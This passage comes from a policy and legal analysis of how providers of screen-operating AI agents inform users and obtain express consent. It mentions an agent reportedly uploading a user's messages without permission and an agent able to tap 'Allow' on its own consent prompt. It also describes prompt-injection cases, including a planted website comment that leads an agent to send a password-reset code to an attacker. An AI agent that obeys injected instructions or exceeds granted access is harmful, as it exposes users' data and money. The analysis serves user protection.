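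The researchers also tested understanding with three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. Eight of 302 people answered all three correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one. 21 percent of answers met that standard, and 53 percent included at least one correct choice. People who had looked at permissions during their last installation got 30.3 percent of their answers right, compared with 18.6 percent for the rest.

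These figures are a historical baseline. Since 2015, Android has asked for many sensitive permissions while the app is running, when the reason for the request is easier to see. Agents pose a different problem because they choose their own steps after the user has read the notice.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, mainly for coding, and surveyed 115 more. Such practitioners should find it easier than most people to understand what an agent does. In the survey, 73.0 percent believed they fully understood what the agent does, yet 62.6 percent had doubted whether it was really doing what it claimed. One interviewee had approved an action and the agent did something other than what they expected.

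Of the 107 respondents who reached the questions about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read such requests carefully, 33.6 percent that they skim, and 20.6 percent that they approve by default. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited respondents partly through their own contacts and online groups about agents. The rise in the reading rate since 2012 is therefore weak evidence about ordinary phone users. Of the respondents, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access. A notice for a screen-operating agent has to correct the impression that reading is harmless, since the agent may send what it reads to a server.

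*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best evidence on people outside the software industry. In August 2026, 113 US residents supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Every permission request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

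Participants each worked under one of three permission designs and approved 371 of 745 requests for actions beyond the task, or about half. The approval rate ranged from 40 to 67 percent depending on the design. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Someone booking a trip may welcome an offer of $12 travel insurance, and nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. It is harder to explain why 35 to 74 percent, depending on the design, let it read private messages that the task did not require.

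Plain descriptions did not lead people to refuse everything outside the task. But Yan gave all participants the same descriptions, so the study can't show whether vaguer ones would have done worse or an explicit warning would have helped. Participants also knew the agent could not touch their real accounts.

Interviews in *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy protection for web agents, found that people only partly understood what screen-operating agents do with data. Ten participants named direct data collection as a risk, and one thought people would probably give more weight to a company's reputation. But a company's reputation does little to protect users against prompt injection.

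A warning can also change opinions without changing behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who talked to a chatbot that flatters its users. A banner saying only that they were talking to an AI made no measurable difference to how they saw it. More explicit banners made them rate the chatbot as less objective, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. Chatbot advice differs from an agent's request for access, so the result applies only loosely, but it suggests that a provider should test what people do after reading a notice as well as what they think of it.

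For the train assistant, the provider could show the notice to people who have never used the product and ask them whether the assistant can see their chats, where the pictures go and whether they can recover a cancelled seat. The provider could then watch whether they stop the assistant when it opens the wrong ticket. If many answer wrongly or don't stop it, the provider should rewrite the notice or narrow the privilege before launch.

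A notice that few people read can still help those who don't read it. Felt and colleagues interviewed 25 people, six of whom had learned about permissions from some kind of review. A journalist or careful customer can warn thousands of users, but only if the notice is specific enough to contain something worth reporting.

### Timing and layers

When people install an assistant, they usually don't know which tasks they will give it. A notice at that point can introduce the company and the assistant's general abilities, but if it lists every privilege, people have to judge risks they have no reason to think about yet.

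The first use of a function is a better moment for the main disclosure. The passenger has just asked for a new train, so she can see why the assistant is asking to use the railway's app. Under China's draft app rules of January 2026, Jiang reports, an app would have to present its data rules prominently when the user first opens it. It could request a permission only when the user turns to the function that needs it, and would have to state the purpose then.

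The assistant can't tell users which ticket it will cancel, or the price of the new one, until it has found them, so some facts have to wait for a last notice just before it acts. Such a notice might read "Cancel the 19:40, seat 7A? The train is full, so you may not get this seat back." The 虎嗅 commentary argues that the weakest point in agent security is shifting to whether users understand each authorisation. But frequent notices tire people, so a provider should save these last notices for acts that are hard to undo.

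Layered notices keep the first layer short by stating only the most important points and leaving the details for people who want to open them. But the first layer can mislead. Android's old installation page, which had three layers, put permission to call phone numbers under the large heading "Services that cost you money". When asked what the permission allowed, 35.3 percent of respondents correctly chose placing calls, but 31.8 percent chose charging purchases to their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect that some people relied on the heading alone.

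The top layer therefore has to be accurate on its own, and the provider should warn of irreversible losses there. Storage periods and technical safeguards can go in the second layer if space is short.

OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* describes a standard first warning used in several of the company's products. A shield with an exclamation mark marks features with risks, most often prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. Users typically find guidance beside the label or behind a "Learn more" link, and OpenAI may remove the label once it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A consistent symbol is easy to recognise, but it looks the same whether the user could lose a draft document or their savings, so the text beside it has to state what is at risk.

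### How Anthropic and OpenAI word their warnings

The table compares the detailed advice that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for users. Anthropic's advice covers letting its model Claude control a computer, and OpenAI's covers its cloud browser, which ChatGPT operates on a remote machine. The sources are Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the Cowork safety page and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

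| The user's question | Anthropic, computer control | OpenAI, cloud browser |
|---|---|---|
| What can it see and do? | See anything visible on the screen or in approved apps; click and type | Read public and signed-in websites; click and fill in forms |
| Where does the data go? | To Anthropic's servers, including local files that Claude opens | To a remote computer; the user's data settings govern how OpenAI handles it |
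| What could go wrong? | A hidden instruction in an email to transfer $1,000 | Prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions, with no worked example |
| What is hard to undo? | Sending messages, making purchases | Confirming bookings, making payments |
| What safeguards exist? | Permission for each app, a list of blocked apps, scans for injected instructions | Permission for new websites, confirmation before consequential acts |
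| How does the user stop it? | Stop Claude at any point | Stop the task; delete saved sessions in settings |

Both cover all six questions, which many privacy notices don't. The clearest warnings describe how an attack leads from an ordinary request to a loss. OpenAI's help page for its retired agent, *ChatGPT agent*, gives the example of a user who asks it to find a restaurant for a group dinner. The agent checks the user's email and calendar, reads a malicious comment on a website, and then fetches a password-reset code from the inbox and sends it to the attacker. In the advice on its desktop app, OpenAI instead warns of "novel risks including data exfiltration and prompt injection", which doesn't tell users who are unfamiliar with those terms what they could lose.

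Anthropic is fairly careful to separate firm limits from expected behaviour. It blocks some investment and cryptocurrency apps by default. It also trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, but says this training is not absolute. It admits that if Claude clicks a link in an email, the link can open in Chrome even when the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing that window but can't stop the link from opening, so a notice that promised "only the apps you choose" would be wrong.

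Anthropic strongly advises against using computer control to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or work in apps that contain other people's personal information. The last part is hard to follow because almost every email and messaging app contains such information, and people often want an agent to handle their messages. Anthropic also says that users remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, but users can't prevent a wrong tap they have no time to notice. Blocking the agent from sensitive apps would therefore protect them better than a warning.

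Anthropic also tells users how likely an attack is to succeed, which is rare. According to its *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, attacks succeeded less than 0.08 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 in internal tests. In the company's May tests of a browser agent on the same model, described in the previous section, the rate was 0.5 percent with safeguards. Different attacks probably explain much of the gap, but a user who sees only the lower figure can't know how much the rate depends on the test. Anthropic has also released newer models since then. A provider that publishes a rate should state which model and test produced it, along with the worst plausible loss.

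These help pages are on the companies' websites, but people make their decisions inside the product. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents from the two companies in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that gave them little insight or control. A notice for the automated reviewer should say that a model checks the agent's actions and can miss something.

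The companies' launch publicity is less informative than their help pages. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent with an example in which the user tells it to look at their calendar and email. The campaign group Privacy International criticises this example in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, asking which permissions the agent needs, how it manages them and what other data it processes.

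A good notice can also go out of date. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's cloud browser page, the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August 2026. According to the current page, the model can't see a password typed into the secure form, but the user stays signed in for future tasks until the session expires. Someone who had read only the old page would still believe the browser could not sign in to their accounts. A provider that adds a power like this should tell existing users inside the product before they next use it, and keep a copy of each version of the notice it showed them.

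### Can anyone say in advance what an agent will do?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, chief executive Sam Altman warned that some risks can't be predicted despite all the company's safeguards and warnings, The Decoder reports. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) partly explains why, noting that one request can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services and other agents, including retries after failures, while the user is away. This leads to the objection that if the provider can't list those actions, it can't honestly tell users what they are agreeing to.

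To judge the risk, the passenger needs to know which apps the train assistant can reach, what it can do there and how bad the outcome could be. She doesn't need to know each step it will take. The objection is right that developers can't predict every step, since the assistant may search by time or by station and may reach a page they never saw. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in discussing its Atlas browser. The places where an agent might meet a hostile instruction are effectively unlimited, but the company can still name likely harms, such as a forwarded email, a payment or deleted files.

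*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) formalises this reply. Institutions already delegate authority by approving rules instead of each decision, and the paper proposes doing the same for agents with a "delegation envelope". The envelope is the set of actions that pass four tests. Roughly, an action must fit what the user meant (semantic), rest on adequate evidence (evidentiary), follow the agreed procedure (procedural) and comply with the organisation's rules (institutional). The agent may act freely inside the envelope and must ask at its edge. If an action falls outside the envelope, the agent must refuse or refer the matter to someone else.

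A system often can't be certain that an action passes, so the paper adds a version based on probability. The agent may take action *a* only if

Pr(*a* passes all four tests) ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. To illustrate with invented numbers, the assistant might need to be 90 percent sure before it reserves a seat, which lapses harmlessly, and 99.9 percent sure before it cancels one. The passenger would not need the formula. Her notice could say that the assistant may reserve seats by itself but will ask before it cancels anything.

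The provider can plainly state a limit on what the agent can do only if something other than the model enforces it, such as a phone that blocks the "cancel" button until the user approves.

The reply is weaker for a general-purpose assistant that controls every app. In the worst case, the assistant could do almost anything the user could do with the phone. A notice saying so would be accurate but would hardly help the user judge a single task. The provider can make the notice meaningful by granting access to one app or function at a time.

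Notice to users is weakest when an agent hands work to other agents. If a railway's agent passes part of a booking to a hotel's agent, the passenger may no longer be able to tell from the notice who holds her identity number or what they can do with it. The provider of her assistant can't describe the limits on the hotel's agent unless the hotel supplies them, so the assistant should stop before it shares her details and tell her who wants them and why.

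## Obtaining express consent

The passenger's answer to the notice is express consent only if she knows what she is agreeing to, is free to refuse, agrees to something specific and shows her agreement by a deliberate act. A clear notice helps with the first condition, but the provider can still fail on the others, for instance by hiding the "No" button or by treating her continued use of the assistant as a yes.

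### The legal elements

When a Chinese company relies on consent to handle personal information, Article 14 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires that the consent be voluntary, explicit and fully informed. The company has to ask again if it changes its purpose, its method or the types of information it handles. Under Article 16, it may not withhold a product or service from someone who declines, unless it needs the information to provide that product or service.

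Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, a request for consent inside a longer document must stand out from the rest of the text. Anyone judging whether consent was free must consider whether the company made its service conditional on data it did not need.

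Both laws let companies handle some data without consent, for example when they need it to perform a contract with the person. An agent provider might therefore have a legal ground for taking screenshots without asking. The three-condition rule would still require it to ask, because the user is agreeing to let the agent see and operate what is on her screen, as well as to the use of her data.

Silence is rarely enough to establish consent. 张颖 (2026), in *阿宝、小微和豆包*, a comparison of three Chinese assistants, cites Article 140 of China's Civil Code, which treats silence as an expression of intent only if a law provides for that, the parties have agreed to it or it fits their usual dealings. Recital 32 of the GDPR rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent. In a July 2026 notice naming 72 apps for various data-protection failings, Chinese regulators also described agreement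 selected by default as a way of seeking consent that is not express, according to 杨 (2026), in *72款违规收集使用个人信息APP遭通报，美中宜和医疗、爱回收在列*. The category containing that fault covers 24 apps, but it also includes missing pop-ups and privacy policies that are hard to open, so the number that used pre-selected agreement is unknown.

A deliberate tap can also fall short of express consent if it covers too much at once. If one "Agree" button covers the terms of service, marketing messages and screen access, the passenger cannot refuse screen access without losing everything else. Her tap also gives little evidence of which of the three she wanted.

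Chinese law addresses part of this problem through separate consent, which a company must request for one kind of processing separately from any other. The Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent when a company gives personal information to another business that will use it for its own purposes (Article 23), makes it public (Article 25), handles sensitive information (Article 29) or sends information abroad (Article 39). The GDPR has no exact counterpart, but it requires explicit consent when an organisation relies on consent to handle health data and other special categories of data. Under recital 43, consent is presumed not to be freely given if people cannot agree separately to different operations where separate choices would be appropriate.

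If the passenger answered the sample notice in the previous section with a single "Allow", her consent would be express, but it would cover both the handling of sensitive information and the transfer of pictures to Singapore, which would be a problem under the Chinese rule. The provider should ask about each separately. It could avoid the question about the transfer by having a model on the phone or on a server in mainland China interpret the pictures, so that they would not be sent overseas.

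In August 2026, the Cyberspace Administration proposed more detailed duties for the largest handlers of personal information, identified partly by whether they hold data on more than 10 million people. A popular phone assistant could easily have that many users. The draft, *大型个人信息处理者个人信息保护规定*, requires separate consent in the same four situations when a company relies on consent. The company would also have to publish a structured list showing, for each function, which permissions it uses, how often it uses them and why it needs any sensitive information. A reviewer could use this list to compare what the provider asked for with what the function needs.

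The user must personally perform the deliberate act of consent. An agent that can simulate taps may be able to press "Allow" on a pop-up, though the software association's standard forbids this. It would be safer for the phone to require something the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint.

### The January 2026 draft rules for apps

According to Conventus Law's *Did you know?*, the draft app rules that the Cyberspace Administration published on 10 January 2026 would apply to ordinary apps, app stores, devices, mini-programs that run inside larger apps, and software components that developers build into their products.

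The draft would have the phone's operating system make some of the consent requests. When an app requests access to the call log, camera, location or microphone, the system would show a pop-up with choices suited to the permission, such as limits on time, frequency or precision, Jiang reports. Phones already offer similar choices for location, often letting users allow access once or share only an approximate position. An advantage of a system pop-up is that the app's designers do not control its layout, though this matters less when the phone's maker supplies the agent or has a partnership with the company that does.

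The train assistant might let users limit its access by time ("until this booking is finished"), by frequency (for this booking only or for every cancelled train), and by precision (to the railway's app instead of the whole screen). However, Jiang's examples of permissions do not include screen reading or simulated input, and Android has no pop-up for INJECT_EVENTS that could be improved. The final rules would protect users of screen-operating agents better if they named screen reading and simulated input.

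Under the draft, an app could ask for a permission only when the user starts using the function that needs it, and the permission would end when the user stops using that function. For example, an app's permission to use the microphone would end once it had finished recording a voice message. According to Conventus Law, the draft would also bar an app from collecting any personal information before the user has agreed to its data rules, and would generally prohibit tracking location in the background.

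These limits are easier to apply when a passenger is holding her phone than when an assistant checks for cancelled trains while she sleeps. The provider could argue that she is still using the function, because she switched it on for the night. A regulator could reply that the assistant is collecting data in the background with nobody watching.

Under the draft, an app could not refuse service to someone who declines or later withdraws consent, unless the information is necessary for the product or service. The effect depends on how broadly the provider defines the service. If the railway offers agents no API, the assistant cannot rebook a train without seeing the railway's app, so it may decline that task when the passenger refuses consent. It should still answer her questions about timetables and set her alarm. A provider could defeat the rule by describing all these tasks as a single "assistant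 service", so the necessity test's narrow definition of functions matters here too.

The draft does not appear to have become law. Public consultation closed on 9 February, and Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, lists the draft as "processing consultation", with no later step. When the authorities named another 30 apps on 20 September, they relied on existing data-protection laws and an older method for identifying violations by apps, according to 中国新闻网's *中央网信办通报30款App个人信息收集使用问题* (2026). The July notice had the same basis. This suggests, but does not prove, that the new rules were not yet in force. The rules may also change, as two earlier drafts about large platforms did when the August draft on large handlers merged and revised them.

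### Granting a privilege and confirming an action

A provider can ask for the user's consent at two levels. A grant gives the agent a privilege, such as permission to read the railway's app, for some period. In an action confirmation, the provider asks the user to approve one act, such as cancelling the 19:40, just before the agent performs it.

Consent to access and confirmation of an action cannot replace each other. When the passenger grants access to the app, the assistant has not yet found a train, so she cannot know which ticket it will cancel. By the time it asks her to confirm the cancellation, it has already seen her identity number and may have sent pictures of it to a server. Confirmation can therefore stop a bad action, but it comes too late to keep her data from being exposed.

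Each grant of permission should be specific enough that the passenger can refuse it without losing unrelated functions. It makes sense to ask for confirmation before an action that is hard to undo, spends money, gives information to someone new or changes who controls an account. These principles give the following results for the train assistant.

| Act | Grant | Action confirmation |
|---|---|---|
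| Read the railway's app, including identity number and journeys | Yes, with separate consent for the sensitive information | No |
| Send pictures of the app to a model abroad | Yes, with its own separate consent | No |
| Search for trains and fill in the form | Covered by access to the app | No |
| Reserve a seat that lapses if unpaid | Covered by access to the app | No, but show the reservation and let her stop it |
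| Cancel the old ticket | Covered by access to the app | Yes, every time |
| Pay the difference | None | She pays herself |
| Read text messages for a code | None | She types the code herself |
| Pass her details to a hotel's agent | Not covered by access to the railway's app | Yes, naming the hotel and the details |
| Change the phone number on the account | Never offered | Never offered |

If the railway exchanges tickets in one step, the assistant can combine the first two acts that need her attention on one screen: "Replace the 19:40, seat 7A, with the 20:15, seat 3F, and pay 35 yuan more?" She then makes one decision with all the information she needs. If the railway makes customers cancel before buying a new ticket, the assistant should reserve the new seat before asking her to give up the old one.

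The text of a confirmation should come from the railway's own booking data where possible. If the assistant writes it after misreading the page, the user will see a convincing request to approve the wrong action. An attacker who has misled the assistant with a fake notice could also influence the wording.

For overnight rebooking, the passenger has to set conditions in advance, for example that the new train must arrive before nine in the morning and cost at most 100 yuan more. This is still express consent, since she chooses the conditions deliberately and knows what they allow. But she is agreeing to a range of outcomes, including some she would have rejected if awake, so the conditions have to be narrow.

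### How Alipay and WeChat ask

张颖 describes how two assistants that appeared in China in June 2026 obtain the user's permission. Both work mainly with mini-programs, but they divide their permission requests differently.

Users can switch the payment app Alipay to its AI version with one tap. By default, this authorises its assistant, 阿宝 (Abao), to use every mini-program and to read bills, orders and household payment records. A user who wants to limit this access has to turn off the authorisations one by one in the settings. The assistant does ask for separate confirmation before sensitive operations involving payments, other movements of money or medical insurance.

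Access between services is off by default in WeChat's assistant, 小微 (Xiaowei), and the user has to authorise it before it can operate mini-programs. For purchases, the user can set up an "AI card", a small separate wallet with its own spending limit and permitted uses. The assistant can recommend a product and prepare the order, but the user has to approve the deduction, enter the password or provide the fingerprint. WeChat blocks some actions altogether, so the assistant will draft a post or a message but will not publish to the user's feed or send a message to many people at once.

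Alipay users grant access to largely unrelated services with one tap when they switch to the AI version. Switching is a deliberate act, so they have done more than stay silent, but someone who wanted help with an electricity bill may also have given access to their shopping history. 张颖 expects that most people will never visit the settings and will share this data without being well informed. The later confirmation protects users' money, but it comes after the agent has read their data. Alipay would find it harder than WeChat to show that the consent was specific.

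Alipay's choice is defensible because people use the assistant to avoid going through menus, and separate requests for a dozen mini-programs would make them go through more. Alipay could keep most of the speed by asking for consent to each mini-program the first time a task requires it. A user who asks about an electricity bill would then authorise only the electricity service.

WeChat protects people other than the user by withholding some acts from the agent. Friends who read a post usually assume that the person named above it chose to publish it, and they cannot refuse a message that an agent composed and sent. 张颖 adds that the restriction avoids disputes over whether the agent's words express the user's intention. Most users only have to tap once, but the restriction is a greater burden on a user who cannot easily tap and who might sensibly want the assistant to send the message too.

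### Approval fatigue

Asking for approval more often does not necessarily give users more control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In White's article, Ashley Zlatinov, who heads product public policy at Anthropic, compares this fatigue to the way people dismiss cookie banners and imagines an agent that asks for approval every 15 or 20 seconds. She suggests that agents always ask in high-risk areas and let users choose where else to be asked.

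The most detailed figures come from coding agents, which ask for permission often because they run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That alone does not prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer might approve just as many if most of the commands are safe and routine, as they probably are.

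The same article describes a more direct test of attention, an Anthropic-funded study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks with the agent. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not what the researchers were measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. When the command appeared early in a session, about 17 percent of testers caught it, but after 50 or more prompts only about 5 percent did.

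Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where losing a file would not have harmed them. Someone protecting their own photographs or savings might look harder. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the drop during a session, because the stakes were the same at the beginning.

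Frequent prompts also lead people to switch prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode, which also removes the few prompts worth reading.

People seem to engage more when asked to approve larger pieces of work. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They must have rejected some plans because they disliked them rather than because they saw a danger. But the rejections show that users read at least some of what they are asked to approve when it describes a whole piece of work in terms they care about.

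If a phone assistant asked for consent at every tap, a task with 100 steps would produce 100 prompts. The train assistant needs to ask only one good question about exchanging the tickets, and its provider should be able to justify any second question. Chinese law makes it harder to limit the number of questions because it requires separate consent for several kinds of processing. The provider can ask for these consents when the passenger first uses the function and need not ask again at every booking unless something changes.

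### Can software give consent for the user?

If people approve almost everything, automated review might replace their approval. Anthropic's automatic mode sends each proposed action to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks it. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the mode returns to asking the user. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several of its coding plans in August 2026, and in October it announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

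The classifier works as a security control. It can detect that deleting a database is dangerous, but it cannot determine whether a passenger would rather take the 20:15 or stay overnight with a friend. The user also may not have agreed to let it decide on their behalf. People who had never chosen a mode receive a notice, and their new sessions then start in automatic mode. This is efficient, but continued use after a notice is not the deliberate act that the test for express consent requires. If a phone assistant replaced the confirmation step for cancelling tickets in this way, the passenger would not have agreed to the cancellation or to having a machine approve it.

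A second approach is to predict what the particular user would have chosen. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 adults in the United States and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants read short scenarios in which they were training a futuristic assistant. In 20 of these scenarios, they decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, answering "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". A quarter of these 20 scenarios included data that the task did not need.

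The researchers then built a model that combined two kinds of evidence. A language model used the person's earlier decisions and details such as age range, education and attitude to privacy. A second system used the decisions of participants with similar histories. The combined model predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. When limited to high-confidence predictions, it was right 94.4 percent of the time but covered only 25.9 percent of requests, leaving the rest to the user.

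These figures look weaker given the mix of answers in the data. The researchers tested the model only on 7,563 "always" and "never" decisions from 181 people. Of those, 5,244 were permissions to share, so approving every request would have scored 69.3 percent. Without the user's earlier choices, the model scored 66.9 percent, slightly worse. With a history from one to four scenarios, it scored 77.7 percent. The test also excluded every decision in which the participant wanted to be asked again, the cases where people were least willing to let a machine decide.

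The model's errors matter more than its average accuracy. It would have granted 15.2 percent of the requests that participants refused. For payment details, its accuracy was only 59.1 percent, mostly because it refused access that people would have allowed. Users whose choices varied between areas of life were harder to predict, and for one of them the model was right 49 percent of the time.

Even when a model correctly predicts that the passenger would say yes, its prediction is not express consent on any ordinary reading of the two laws. Consent requires the person to do something that indicates their wishes. The model only infers those wishes from past decisions and the choices of similar people, and the passenger may not know that the model has made a prediction. She has not seen the particular request, so she is not informed about it, and she has done nothing to indicate agreement.

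Predicting people's decisions would also reproduce their mistakes. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study often shared more than a task required. When they wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. A model trained on those decisions could reproduce the oversharing perfectly, and each case would count as a correct prediction.

A user can expressly authorise a rule and let software apply it. If a passenger chooses "always let the assistant use my seat preferences when it books trains", she has consented to each later use because she can tell in advance what the rule covers. Tapping "Agree" beneath "let the assistant share whatever it thinks I would share" would not be express consent, because she would not know what she had agreed to.

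A provider can still use predictions to save her time. The software could refuse a request automatically when it predicts that she would refuse, because a refusal gives the agent nothing that needs her consent. Some of these refusals would be wrong, so she should be able to see and reverse them. The software could also draw her attention to requests where its prediction has low confidence. It should not select "Allow" for her in advance, because that would amount to a pre-ticked box. Wu and colleagues present the model as an early exploration and expect users to decide uncertain cases.

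### People who never agreed

While the passenger's assistant is reading the railway's app, a message from her brother about his divorce may appear at the top of the screen. He has not agreed to screen reading, and he probably does not know that an assistant is involved. Under both laws, consent comes from the person whose information it is, so the passenger's consent to screen reading cannot replace his.

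These rules usually do not apply to the passenger herself. China's Personal Information Protection Law exempts individuals who handle information for personal or family affairs, and the GDPR has a similar exemption for purely personal or household activity. A company that copies the message to its servers and decides how to use it cannot rely on her exemption.

In the EU, the provider might claim a legitimate interest in processing the message, but it would have to weigh that interest against the brother's rights. If the message described his health, the provider would need a further justification, because health data is a special category. The Chinese law does not list legitimate interests as a ground for processing. The provider also cannot easily claim that it needs the message to perform a contract with the brother, because they have no contract.

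The January draft would partly address this by barring apps from using access to contacts, call logs or text messages to collect other people's information, unless they need to for functions such as communication, adding friends or backing up data. An assistant that drafts a reply to the brother could plausibly claim to be serving communication, but one that searches the inbox for a railway code could not. As Jiang describes it, the rule is about permissions of that kind, so it is less clear how it would apply to an assistant that reads the same message off the screen.

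Asking the brother for consent is hardly practical, and asking everyone who might send a message is even less so. The provider has to protect him in other ways, chiefly by keeping notifications out of screenshots and, where possible, interpreting the screen on the phone itself. If a screenshot still captures a message, the provider should delete the screenshot promptly and keep it out of training data. Consent offers people in his position almost no protection, so they depend on the provider having limited the privilege and assessed its risks properly.

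### Children and others who cannot consent alone

Article 31 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to get consent from a parent or other guardian before it handles the personal information of a child under 14. Article 28 treats all personal information about these children as sensitive, so even a list of a child's favourite films gets stricter protection. The August draft on large handlers would require them to give guardians a convenient way to give and withdraw consent. Under Article 8 of the GDPR, a child can generally consent to an online service from the age of 16, although each EU country may lower this to 13. Below that age, the company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent has agreed.

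An agent makes these rules harder to follow because the person using the device may not be the person who consented. A father may accept every notice on his phone and then hand it to his ten-year-old, who asks the assistant to buy something in a game. The request looks valid because it comes from an account whose owner has consented. An action confirmation helps if it requires the father's fingerprint, but a simple "Yes" button would let the child approve the purchase.

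A 15-year-old in China can consent to the handling of their own data but may need a guardian's approval for some purchases. Under the Civil Code, someone aged 8 to 17 generally needs that approval for a transaction unless it purely benefits them or suits their age and understanding. A teenager could therefore let the train assistant read their booking and buy a cheap local ticket, but might need a parent to approve an expensive journey across the country. The provider could let families set a spending limit and send any purchase above it to the parent's phone for approval.

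Some adults need a guardian to decide for them, and others understand one choice better than another. A man with early dementia may know which train he wants but not what it means to send pictures to a foreign server. If he is asked about each separately, he can choose the train himself and get help deciding whether to send the pictures.

Disability alone does not prevent anyone from consenting, but a badly designed prompt can. A blind user may need her screen reader to read the notice aloud and select her answer. If the phone blocks all software from the consent screen to stop the agent from approving its own request, it also blocks her screen reader. The phone has to distinguish between the two programs, even though both may use the same accessibility service.

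## What operating systems and other apps allow after the user agrees

Even if the passenger has read a clear notice and deliberately allowed the assistant to use the railway's app, the operating system's maker and the railway can still stop it. The operating system's maker controls what any program on the device can access, and the railway decides what it will accept in its own app. During 2026, Apple and Google narrowed the access users can give agents, while courts and companies in China and the United States disagreed over whether an app's operator may block an agent acting for one of its own customers.

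### Apple's changes to macOS

Full Disk Access is the Mac's version of access to all files. Apple introduced it in 2018, according to 爱范儿's *苹果突发收紧 Mac 权限，全是 AI 惹的祸* (2026). Before then, a Mac program could read any file that the user's account could read. Now macOS keeps programs out of mail, messages, browsing history and backups unless the user switches on Full Disk Access for them. Apple left this exception for backup, antivirus and company IT software, which has to read the whole disk but doesn't need to understand the user's mail. A personal agent, by contrast, reads mail and chats to learn about the user's plans and contacts. On an iPhone or iPad, an agent cannot read mail and chats directly even if the user accepts every prompt.

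A dispute over Muse, Meta's personal agent, seems to have prompted Apple to act. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, reports that the journalist Jason Aten accused Muse of uploading his Messages database without permission. Meta replied that Muse could read messages only if the user had granted Full Disk Access and turned on a Messages connector in Muse. Aten wrote that he had declined the connector and later found it on. Heer finds Aten's account confusing, and the developer Jeff Johnson, who tried to reproduce the events, concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. If Johnson is right, macOS already allowed Muse to read the messages, and only a setting that Meta controlled could prevent it from doing so.

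Apple announced on 2 October that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) reproduces its notice to developers, which named no company. Apple wrote that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed people's files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding, and that the risk would grow as agents became more capable and autonomous. It added that such access could also harm the people its users write to, who have not agreed to it. In future, granting the permission would require "very explicit user action".

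The new controls appeared on 16 November in the second test version of macOS 27.3. Apple began by splitting a permission called Device Control and Data Access in two. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes a 9to5Mac report that in macOS 27.2 this single switch let an app send email, edit contacts and photos, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. The new Accessibility permission is for assistive technology such as screen readers, and System & App Protection Override is for other software that controls apps. The split lets Apple restrict agents without restricting screen readers, which was hard while both relied on the same switch.

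Apple also lets users limit access to particular folders and apps. Someone can let an agent control Mail but not Messages, or open one protected folder instead of the whole disk. A Mac version of the train assistant could therefore control only the railway's app. The limit would probably help less if the railway had only a website, because an agent that controls the browser could reach every site where the passenger was signed in.

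Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that users can also make an app ask each time it needs access. This suits an assistant that rebooks a train once a month, but for one that works all day, it would cause the same approval fatigue seen with coding agents.

A new menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another through the override permission. Early testers complained that they could not dismiss it, even for apps they had already approved, such as window-management tools. If a window manager keeps the indicator lit all day, users get little warning when an agent starts to act. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, mentions a reported command that turns the indicator off, but most people will never use it.

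Developers of disk-backup and assistive tools can apply to Apple for an entitlement, a right attached to an app, so that new users can install their software much as they did before. Apple said that known apps would keep the old behaviour for now, even without the entitlement. Apple has thus judged necessity for whole categories of software, but it has announced no similar route for agents.

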